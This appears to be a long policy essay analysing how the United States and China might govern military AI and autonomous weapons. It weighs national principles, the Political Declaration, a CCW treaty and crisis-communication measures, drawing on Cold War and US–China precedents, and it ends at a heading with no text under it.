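Allen thought talks with Chinese diplomats could not replace talks with the PLA, because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, while the Foreign Ministry is part of the government. Xi leads both, but the ministry cannot speak for the PLA as authoritatively as the State Department can speak about American forces. A Chinese diplomat in Geneva may therefore sincerely support human control and still have no say over what the PLA builds.

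Allen also explained why the PLA had little reason to talk. The United States was already publishing its principles and procedures, so China could learn about them without giving anything in return. China was already winning praise for calling for dialogue, and dialogue itself would have required it to answer questions about its testing. Even some Chinese officers had argued for more rules, including Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, who wrote in the *New York Times* in 2020 that both countries would need them for AI.

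The two refusals are the best evidence in the article, and Allen was in a position to know about them. But he gives no dates, does not identify the meetings and reports no reason from the Chinese side. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the requests at the time. A military would refuse such talks if it wanted to hide reckless programmes, but also if it feared revealing weak testing or disliked letting the Pentagon choose the agenda. The refusals also came before the two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

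### The case for a sincere but minimal position

Chinese diplomats do not accept that their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed some of China's delegates to the GGE for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. In a passage reproduced in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates said that technology could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the ban would cover weapons that the United States might actually build. The interviews are useful as a record of the delegates' stated reasons, but diplomats would be unlikely to tell foreign researchers if their proposal were insincere.

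The PLA may also have its own reasons to reject uncontrollable weapons. Kania, who is otherwise suspicious of the proposal, thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons in battle. Its commanders like centralized control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much discretion. The Party also expects obedience from machines. A chatbot in China went offline after it answered "No" when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. If Kania is right, China could sincerely support a ban because it would not have to give up anything it wants.

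Chinese experts have also discussed the risks of losing control. In its 2018 position paper, China doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said that human involvement would help prevent indiscriminate killing after a weapon had broken away from human control. Kania found in 2020 that a limited number of Chinese military scientists were paying more attention to safety, law and ethics. CSET found similar worries about testing and standards in its study of Chinese military writing. This makes it harder to believe that China talks about control only for foreign audiences. It is weaker evidence about policy, because the PLA had published no account of how it tests such weapons when Kania wrote.

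Supporters of a narrow ban can argue that it is the only kind the major powers might accept. The blinding-laser protocol also covered a small class of weapons, and states agreed on it before those lasers became common on the battlefield. A ban on weapons that meet all five of China's criteria would establish that some autonomous weapons are illegal, and later negotiations could extend it to others. Kania warned, however, that such a ban would implicitly legitimize everything it left out. The comparison with lasers is also imperfect, because engineers could identify a laser designed to blind people, whereas it is hard to name any weapon programme that meets all five criteria.

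Several other states share China's wish to limit the definition. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, says India, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine also insisted on the word "lethal", and suspects that some of the states insisting on it hope to delay negotiations or to cover fewer weapons. Russia (2018) had defended the CCW as a place to balance humanitarian concerns with "legitimate defense interests", and China's 2022 paper makes the same argument. According to the United Nations transcript of the 2026 session, Turkey insisted that the definition keep excluding systems whose specific targets people have chosen. The United States wanted the definition to require "lethal force". It had also refused the term "human control" that March, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

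Still, none of these proposals is as narrow as China's. The American wording would cover a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal force without human intervention, even if it lacked the other features China requires, which are being unstoppable, indiscriminate and capable of learning. But the American text only describes the weapons under discussion, and Washington has not offered to ban them, so even China's very limited ban would prohibit more than the United States has offered to.

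China does address development to some extent. In 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, asked countries, "especially great powers", to "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", the South China Morning Post reported. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the request in 2025. Americans will notice that the request sets no limit and seems to be addressed mainly to them.

### What would tell a tactic from a minimum

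The United States could test China's sincerity by offering China's own definition as the text of a protocol that also covers development and transfer. If China sincerely regards the five criteria as a minimum, it should have little difficulty accepting, because the PLA would lose nothing it is known to want. If its diplomats then raised new conditions, the American suspicion would look much more justified. More speeches about human control or more Chinese drones would not help settle the question, since both are likely whether or not China is sincere. The United States would give up almost no weapons by making the offer, but it would have to accept a binding treaty in principle, which it has resisted.

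The PLA could also provide evidence by publishing its own rules. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09. A rule that Chinese forces may field only weapons they can suspend at any time would bind China's officers to the position it takes in diplomacy. Outsiders could not easily check compliance, but Chinese engineers and commanders would at least have a standard to follow.

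China's conduct in the GGE supports the suspicion less than its definition does. A government that wanted only to delay might have blocked the basic elements that the group agreed in September 2026, but China let them through. It gave up little by doing so, because the text did not commit anyone to a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result of the November review conference to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

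The most useful question for American diplomats to ask may be whether China would ban a weapon that nobody can stop but that does not learn. If China agreed to ban it, a weapon would no longer have to meet all five criteria to be banned. If China called it acceptable, it would contradict its own 2022 paper, which says that people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time.

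## National principles or a binding treaty: the case for each

Doubts about a government's motives don't show whether national principles or a treaty would work better. American officials could be right that a treaty would fail even if they are using principles to avoid one, and a ban could change nothing even if China sincerely wants it.

### Existing law and voluntary norms

American officials start from existing law. International humanitarian law covers every weapon, old or new, so a commander who sends a drone that cannot tell an ambulance from a tank into a crowded town already breaks the law. On this view, states mainly lack a detailed understanding of how the old rules apply to new weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegation asked for several more years of work on that question, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review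 Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. It also wanted states to tell one another, voluntarily, how they meet their legal duties when they use autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate took a harder line, seeing no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thought each state should decide for itself how to keep human control.

Definitions are another difficulty, because they can go out of date or pick the wrong feature. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Critics say the American wording is so broad that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition requires a weapon to expand its abilities beyond human expectations, much like China's criterion of evolution, and so excludes most weapons in service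 today. Even a definition of the right breadth can group together weapons that behave differently. Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking munition from the late 1980s, follows simple rules and behaves predictably, while a newer weapon might use a neural network that learned to recognize vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in a desert.

A government can correct its own definition quickly. The Pentagon needed only its deputy secretary's approval to replace the 2012 directive, whereas changing a CCW protocol takes another round of diplomacy. But a definition need not mention any particular technology. The one the GGE agreed in September 2026 is based on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say general principles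 lack concrete mechanisms and metrics. They want more technical rules, which could go into a treaty or a national directive.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon adviser, and Lauren Kahn of CSET worry more about the gap between diplomats and soldiers. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written after the A Coruña summit, they argue that armed forces are already using AI in Ukraine and Gaza and want to learn how to do so safely, but many have patchy policies or none, and little chance to learn from others. Negotiators who spend years on binding rules may end up regulating weapons that no longer resemble the ones in use, while voluntary meetings such as REAIM can involve officers and engineers sooner. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, makes a similar case, calling REAIM a pragmatic place to try out safeguards that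 are stuck in UN bodies. It also acknowledges that the absence of the major powers limits what REAIM can do. Voluntary texts do not automatically attract more support than treaties, either. Only 35 governments endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, compared with about 60 for each of its predecessors.

The objection most relevant to the United States and China is that a treaty nobody can check burdens only the states that obey it. Tsagas (2026), in *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI*, describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries promise not to field drones that choose their own targets. They would be safer if both kept the promise. But if China keeps it, the United States gains an advantage by cheating, and if China cheats, the United States needs the drones even more. China faces the same choice. A software update may be all that separates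 a permitted drone from a forbidden one, so neither government can count on catching the other in time.

This is a serious objection to a ban on useful weapons, but it does not obviously favour national principles. A national principle is meant to burden only the country that adopts it. The Pentagon can accept this because testing and training make its own weapons work better, whatever China does, and because the deputy secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent. The dilemma therefore applies mainly to rules that would require a military to give up some advantage. Rules that every competent military would want anyway should last, whether as national principles or in a treaty.

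### Whether practice can harden into a norm

Supporters of voluntary norms also expect good practice to spread. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS say the Pentagon could help allies adopt common testing methods and technical standards, since their military AI needs to work with American systems. They add that the State Department could show a wider group of countries how to make sure that weapons perform as designed.

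Their best example is human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have made similar statements supporting it, and Xi affirmed it with Biden in 2024, all without a treaty. The three analysts want Washington and Beijing to bring in the other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify the commitment. Xi's affirmation shows that China can accept a voluntary norm on AI, at least when it concerns a decision no leader wants to hand over to a machine.

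The Geneva definition is a less obvious example. According to the chair, it draws the same line as Directive 3000.09 between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a whole category of targets. So an American rule matches a text that the GGE adopted by consensus, with China participating. Zhu and Su would probably see this as confirming their complaint that whoever writes the vocabulary first shapes the international rules.

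Such norms become binding custom only if states generally follow them and also believe that the law requires them to. States that don't want to be bound can keep denying that they hold this belief. Before the GGE adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said that the word "must" in the text reflected only existing duties and that Turkey's acceptance did not make the wording customary law. The Political Declaration has a similar effect, because its endorsers follow it on the understanding that they have no legal duty to do so.

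### What endorsers of the Political Declaration promise

The declaration covers more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" also includes intelligence analysis, decision support, payroll and software that helps choose officers for promotion. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped write the declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not.

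AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out ten measures:

- Get military organizations to adopt and implement the principles.
- Take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians.
- Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons.
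- Minimize unintended bias.
- Make sure that personnel take appropriate care.
- Use methods, data and documentation that the country's own defence personnel can understand and audit.
- Train users to know a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.
- Give each system a well-defined use.
- Test it rigorously for that use throughout its life, and monitor any system that keeps learning.
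- Build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

These measures draw heavily on Pentagon policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the American "equitable" principle and cite the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. They add that the measure on auditing gives foreigners no right to inspect anything.

Endorsers also commit to implement the measures, announce their support and release "appropriate information" about implementation. They agree to support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to one another and refine or add measures, and encourage other states to join. The text does not ban any weapon, set a deadline, require a standard report or create a body to judge whether endorsers have kept their commitments. The State Department's first version, in February 2023, included a promise of human control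 over nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped it.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and 54 by the following March, when the State Department hosted a two-day meeting. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 people from 60 countries attended and that the endorsers planned three working groups. Austria, one of the most persistent advocates of a treaty, agreed to help chair them, so its government apparently saw no need to choose between the declaration and a treaty. China has not endorsed the declaration.

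### The argument for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promote humanitarian law, agrees with the United States that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, but it wants a treaty because governments interpret that law differently. In the ICRC's 2023 *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the President*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric warned that without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". They asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026.

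Militaries can interpret the duty to limit the effects of an attack differently. One might let a loitering munition search an area for an hour, while its officers still have a good idea of who is there. Another might allow two days, by which time a column of refugees could have arrived. Both could claim to be obeying the law. At the September 2026 meeting, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. American principles cannot resolve these differences because they settle only the American interpretation.

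The dangers of autonomous weapons are also easier to prevent before many countries have stocks and factories to protect. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, in a statement the ICRC published, and said the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of machines targeting people autonomously. In its working paper that month, the ICRC worried that armed groups would acquire or modify such weapons and that police forces might start using them.

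Supporters of national principles and supporters of a treaty both complain that diplomacy is slow. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that voluntary cooperation should not wait for it. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but his government and six others wanted to open treaty negotiations at once. The November review conference extended the talks by two years, the Associated Press reported. Austria had argued beforehand that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues left over from the last one. Its argument seems right where governments disagree about what to ban, but is less convincing on technical matters such as testing, where the Americans could reasonably say that experts needed more time.

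Supporters of a treaty disagree about what to do if a major power keeps blocking it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants willing states to go ahead without the others. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned against leaving the CCW because separate forums could deepen the divisions. A treaty among willing states could have clearer rules but still not address the US–China problem, because both countries could stay out, as they have with the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines.

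### Two tiers: prohibitions and restrictions

Few governments that favor a treaty want to ban every autonomous weapon. The August appeal did not call for a blanket ban, as PBS noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Most proposals would prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) sets out this approach in treaty-like language.

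The prohibited tier contains the bans that Nigeria's delegate described in 2026, plus a ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The same munition might be legal over an empty sea and illegal over a town, because people's ability to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects depends on where they use it. States would not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that can never be used lawfully, except the few they need for training and developing defences.

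Other autonomous weapons would be legal under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists several ways to provide it:

- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, even by learning as it goes.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
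- Humans assess the legal duties within a responsible chain of command.

Most of these measures use the verb "should", so negotiators would still have to decide which would become duties. The text the GGE adopted in September 2026 kept the two tiers but lost some detail. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said experts still had to work on limits to a weapon's ability to change its mission and on reviews of modified weapons.

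The ICRC thought even the July 2026 draft left out the most important new rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Humanitarian law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking them.

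It also wanted to restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and is protected again once they get off. A tank's status changes less easily, so a weapon that targets tanks is less likely to hit something civilian.

These rules would leave armed forces with many autonomous weapons. A loitering munition that attacks military radars could stay legal if its users limited the time and area of its search and it disabled itself afterwards. A ship's defence system could still shoot down missiles. A drone swarm could hunt tanks, but its users could not set it to attack soldiers or civilian trucks borrowed by the military. That restriction would be a real sacrifice for an army that expects to fight large numbers of infantry, and it would go further beyond existing law than any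 other part of a treaty.

The ICRC said its additions were needed so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. In saying this, it partly conceded the American point, since many of the agreed prohibitions repeat existing duties. A treaty with only those prohibitions would help states agree on what the law means, but it might not change many weapons.

### What each kind of rule can do

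A treaty can do five jobs that bear on distrust between rivals. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Job | National principle | Political declaration | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition | No, each government writes its own | Partly, in broad terms | Yes, if negotiators agree on one |
| Reciprocal duty | No | A political promise among endorsers | A legal duty among parties |
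| Exchange of information | Whatever the government publishes | "Appropriate information" | Can require regular reports |
| Settling disputes | No | Discussion, without a procedure | Can require consultation or provide for complaints |
| Cost of leaving | Mainly domestic | Reputation | Formal notice, delay and diplomatic damage |

National principles are weakest on reciprocity. If the Pentagon requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon, China gains some information but has no obligation to reciprocate. A declaration could create a political expectation on both sides, but only if both endorsed it.

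The United States and China have accepted stronger arrangements for other weapons. Both belong to the CCW's amended protocol on landmines, which requires parties to report annually and consult one another about problems of interpretation. A state that leaves the CCW must give a year's notice and remains bound during any armed conflict it is already fighting. These rules do not guarantee compliance, but they give a government with a complaint a text to cite and a procedure to use.

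A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily do all five jobs well. The December 2025 draft only encourages states to exchange information about legal reviews, and it lets them withhold it to protect national security or commercial secrets. It asks each state to investigate its own incidents and includes no procedure for foreign complaints. Negotiators often add such clauses late, and the draft was still a set of elements rather than a finished treaty. Still, if the draft became binding as written, it would provide a definition and a shared duty but little new information about a rival's weapons.

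A treaty can require testing, but national rules are better for giving engineers detailed instructions on how to do it and for training commanders on the particular weapon they use. The Political Declaration also covers software that recommends targets to a human officer, which the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out. Switzerland told the September meeting that it wanted a binding instrument but would consider combining it with political commitments. That combination would also make sense for the United States and China, because national principles can reduce accidents within one military but are not a promise its rival can rely on.

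### Biological weapons: a renunciation, a treaty and a secret breach

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. It took effect in 1975. Tech Policy Press' *Why fear matters in governing military AI* attributes the convention to pressure from governments, scientists and public health organizations, so Nixon's decision was probably one cause among several.

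The episode is good evidence that a government acting alone can help bring about a treaty, but not that acting alone is enough, since Nixon also wanted the treaty. He renounced an entire class of weapons, whereas the Pentagon's AI principles rule out none. He also gave up relatively little, because American officials doubted the military value of germ weapons and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while neither Washington nor Beijing regards AI as dispensable.

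The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the programme had continued. The convention did not provide for inspections, which might have exposed the programme earlier.

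Critics of treaties that cannot be verified can fairly cite this case, but the convention did not cause the American disadvantage, because Nixon had already disarmed without it. If each country had only declared a national principle, the Soviet Union could still have built the same weapons, and the United States could not have alleged a treaty breach when it asked Moscow about Sverdlovsk in 1980. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that, despite Nixon's promise, he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret.

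The convention also partly addresses the worry that definitions become outdated. It covers biological agents of any origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it applies to organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972. Its weakness was that nobody could check compliance, which a better definition would not have fixed.

### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

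In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. Canada made the same pledge within weeks, and more than 30 countries had joined by the end of 2023. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same pledge. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

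No treaty could have spread as fast as the pledge did. It helped that the pledge named one act, destroying a satellite, which is easy to recognize because radars in several countries can track the debris. Foreign governments have no similar way to observe whether an American officer exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". A voluntary promise about AI would probably spread further if it covered something as easy to observe as satellite debris.

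Many countries joined the pledge, but most had never planned the tests they gave up. Only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed a satellite with an anti-satellite missile, and of these only the United States made the pledge. Russia and China criticized the pledge for leaving countries free to build and keep the missiles. They preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space, which the United States rejected partly because it had no means of verification.

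## The case for building confidence before negotiating limits

Even when two governments distrust each other too much to agree on limits, they can still try to avoid a war that neither wants, and some analysts would start with that shared interest. McKeon and Melamed, in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, recommend that the United States begin with dialogue, use it to reach transparency and confidence-building measures, and treat limits on weapons as a longer-term goal.

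Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) applied the idea to AI in November, after Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel is meant to make each rival more transparent and easier to reach, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Lonergan's main point is that it is not arms control. It would not slow either country's development of AI or change which of them is ahead, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

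Lonergan thinks both governments face a trade-off because they want the military advantages of AI but also fear what it could do in a crisis between nuclear powers. A measure that doesn't restrict their competition should be easier for them to accept than a limit. However, they may fear different dangers, since China also treats AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule.

### How a misreading escalates

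*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation from the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks and harder to hit.

In a misreading involving AI, a software fault might send an American uncrewed boat in the South China Sea speeding toward a Chinese destroyer, whose crew could mistake the fault for a deliberate attack.

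1. The destroyer's crew cannot tell whether the boat is faulty or carrying explosives. An agreed rule that uncrewed boats keep a set distance from warships, and signal when they lose control, would make such an approach rarer and easier to interpret.
2. The captain has perhaps two minutes and assumes the worst, since a wrong guess could cost the ship. If the US Navy had given notice of a trial in the area, the captain would have an innocent explanation to consider.
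3. The destroyer sinks the boat. American commanders do not yet know about the fault, so they see an unprovoked attack and send more ships.
4. Chinese commanders take the new ships as proof that the boat was the start of an attack. A working hotline would let the two sides compare accounts before the ships arrive.

In an article that CNAS (2022) reposted, Fedasiuk warned that a weapon on high alert, such as a ship's defence system, could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. A hotline is too slow to stop that, so for AI, rules and notices that governments agree on beforehand probably matter more than hotlines.

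William Ury, a negotiation expert, listed four things that make decisions in a crisis more dangerous: little time, high stakes, missing information and few usable options. In *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh use Ury's list to explain what such measures are for. They also cite the analyst Richard Darilek, who thought the main benefit was giving rivals a right to ask each other questions and expect answers.

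None of this helps against a government that intends to attack. Such a government could use the same channels to deceive. Ury also warned that true information can cause escalation if it arrives at a bad moment. Even in Swaine's simulation, a message about the carrier might not have calmed the Chinese team, because the new position did suit an attack.

### What the Cold War agreements achieved

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a hotline the next year, using teletype rather than telephone so leaders could read a message carefully before they replied.

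The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Moscow could have taken them for the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Washington and Moscow went on to use the hotline dozens of times. In 1983 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

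The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for the US and Soviet navies. Their ships had been bumping each other, and both ships and aircraft had made threatening moves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required them to avoid collisions, keep out of each other's formations and hold surveillance ships at a safe distance. The Soviet Union took more than two years to accept the American invitation to talks, but naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and the lack of political attention.

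The two navies also met every year to review complaints. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans still attended the review but declined the lavish social events (Naval Historical Foundation, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations*, 2022). *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), by Zhou Bo of the PLA, credits the agreement with a significant fall in incidents but gives no figures. Zhou later called for rules on AI.

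The agreement covered the high seas and could not settle disputes about who was allowed to sail where. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, which had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The two governments resolved that legal question separately in 1989.

On land, the worry was that an exercise might turn into an invasion. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres in Europe with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. In September 1981, while the Polish government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise called Zapad-81. Its notice left out basic details, including the number of troops, so Western and neutral governments had little information at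 a time when they had particular reason to want it.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 was much stricter. It required 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and it made states invite observers to the larger ones. A state that suspected an undeclared exercise could demand an inspection, and the host had no right to refuse. American inspectors made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for decades, so their arrival was probably the clearest result of the effort.

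### The US–China agreements

China and the United States signed their maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings about safety but gave pilots and captains no rules to follow when they encountered each other. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

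More agreements followed, including one in 2008 to set up a telephone link between the defence ministries. *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020) cites the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that the two militaries used the link only four times up to 2014. That year, after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft, the governments signed two memoranda, one on notification and one on encounters.

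The notification memorandum requires less than its name suggests. The US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) has two annexes, one on briefings about policy documents, such as white papers, and the other on invitations to watch exercises. Unlike the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements, neither annex sets a number of troops above which a government must give notice. Participation is voluntary, and either side can end the arrangement by writing to the other. The memorandum does require an annual meeting, similar to the old naval reviews, at which colonels assess the previous year.

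The encounter rules are closer to the 1972 agreement. Zhou praised them for addressing the sailors and pilots who meet, unlike the existing high-level dialogues. They did not prevent a later rise in risky encounters. The US Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific* quotes a Pentagon report that counted more than 180 coercive and risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported far fewer after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military talks. The rules had not changed, so the drop was probably due to politics.

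Freeman and McFarland's record of crises is no more encouraging for anyone who expects the hotlines to work as the Soviet one did.

| Crisis | What happened to the American message |
|---|---|
| 1999: US forces bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: EP-3 collision | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
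| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020: China fears an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart by telephone |
| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused Austin's call |

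CNN (2023) reported that the Pentagon asked China for a call immediately after the United States shot down the balloon in 2023. China's Defence Ministry replied that the "irresponsible" American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023). American officials thought the hotline was meant for exactly this kind of incident.

The line's one clear success came in 2020, when China's leaders thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted to know whether it was. Retired officers and scholars also helped by telling the Pentagon, through unofficial channels, how worried Beijing was. After the balloon incident, China seems to have feared no attack and lost little by staying silent. The line may therefore be more useful in a real war scare than its overall record suggests, although one case is limited evidence.

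The Chinese system also makes quick answers difficult. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak for the government, and anyone who talks to a foreign military without permission risks accusations of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland therefore favor a text-only line, on which an officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying.

### The Chinese objection to safety rules

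Many Chinese officials and officers think the American emphasis on safety rules avoids the main issue, which is why American forces operate near China at all. Zhou pointed out that the potentially deadly encounters had all taken place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. He compared the US Navy to an intruder in a courtyard and wrote that China would not "legalize" its activities in the zone. The United States holds that international law allows it to operate in those waters.

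China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, made the same argument in Singapore in June 2023. Asked about guardrails and confidence-building measures, he said Western countries should mind their own business and stay out of the waters and airspace near China, according to Asialink's *All talk, no dialogue on Asian security*. Freeman and McFarland sum up the objection as "seatbelts for speeders", meaning that a driver who feels safer drives faster.

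The objection makes strategic sense. The economist Thomas Schelling described how a state can deter a rival with a danger that neither fully controls. If American pilots worry that a Chinese fighter might hit them, Washington has a reason to fly fewer patrols, and rules that remove the danger would take away that reason. China therefore gains from keeping encounters dangerous, at some risk to its own pilots.

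Stokes and Cooper make an almost identical argument from the American side. They worry that China's leaders may take more risks against weaker neighbours if they become confident that the US military will not escalate. When Stokes and Cooper wrote, China had mostly avoided crisis agreements with those neighbours. It has since agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, so it does not reject such agreements on principle.

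Zhou still called the 2014 rules "a good beginning". He liked that they name no location, because the growing Chinese navy will meet American ships in more places. As China patrols farther from home, it should want the protection of such rules more. The two militaries have at least kept discussing them. CGTN (2026) reported that they met in Hawaii in May 2026 and reviewed how the rules had worked.

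For AI, the objection applies mainly to machines that patrol. Rules for American sea drones near China would make drone patrols safer and perhaps more frequent. A warning that a missile-detection system had malfunctioned would not make patrols easier, so China would have less reason to refuse it.

### The American fear of talk without restraint

Critics in Washington worry that meetings become a substitute for results. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* argued in 2022 that a new hotline would give false hope of settling disputes faster in a crisis. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* says American officials became so attached to arms agreements with the Soviet Union that they overlooked poor results.

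China's habit of suspending contacts gives the critics a better argument. In 2018 it cancelled a meeting between the two countries' joint staffs in protest at American sanctions. If Beijing can stop talks as a punishment and then treat their return as a favour, the United States may end up making concessions for the same channel several times. That is a good reason not to offer concessions for a channel, but it does not justify refusing one that requires none. Military planners would also be unwise to assume that China will answer when the United States calls.

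A deeper disagreement concerns what should come first. American analysts usually expect small practical measures to produce trust. Witherspoon and colleagues found that Chinese experts tend to start with the overall relationship and general principles, and leave technical details for later. A Chinese official can therefore see an American proposal for a hotline as an attempt to skip the more important work of improving relations and agreeing on principles, while an American official can see the demand for better relations as a way to avoid practical steps.

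### Why AI is harder to observe than ships

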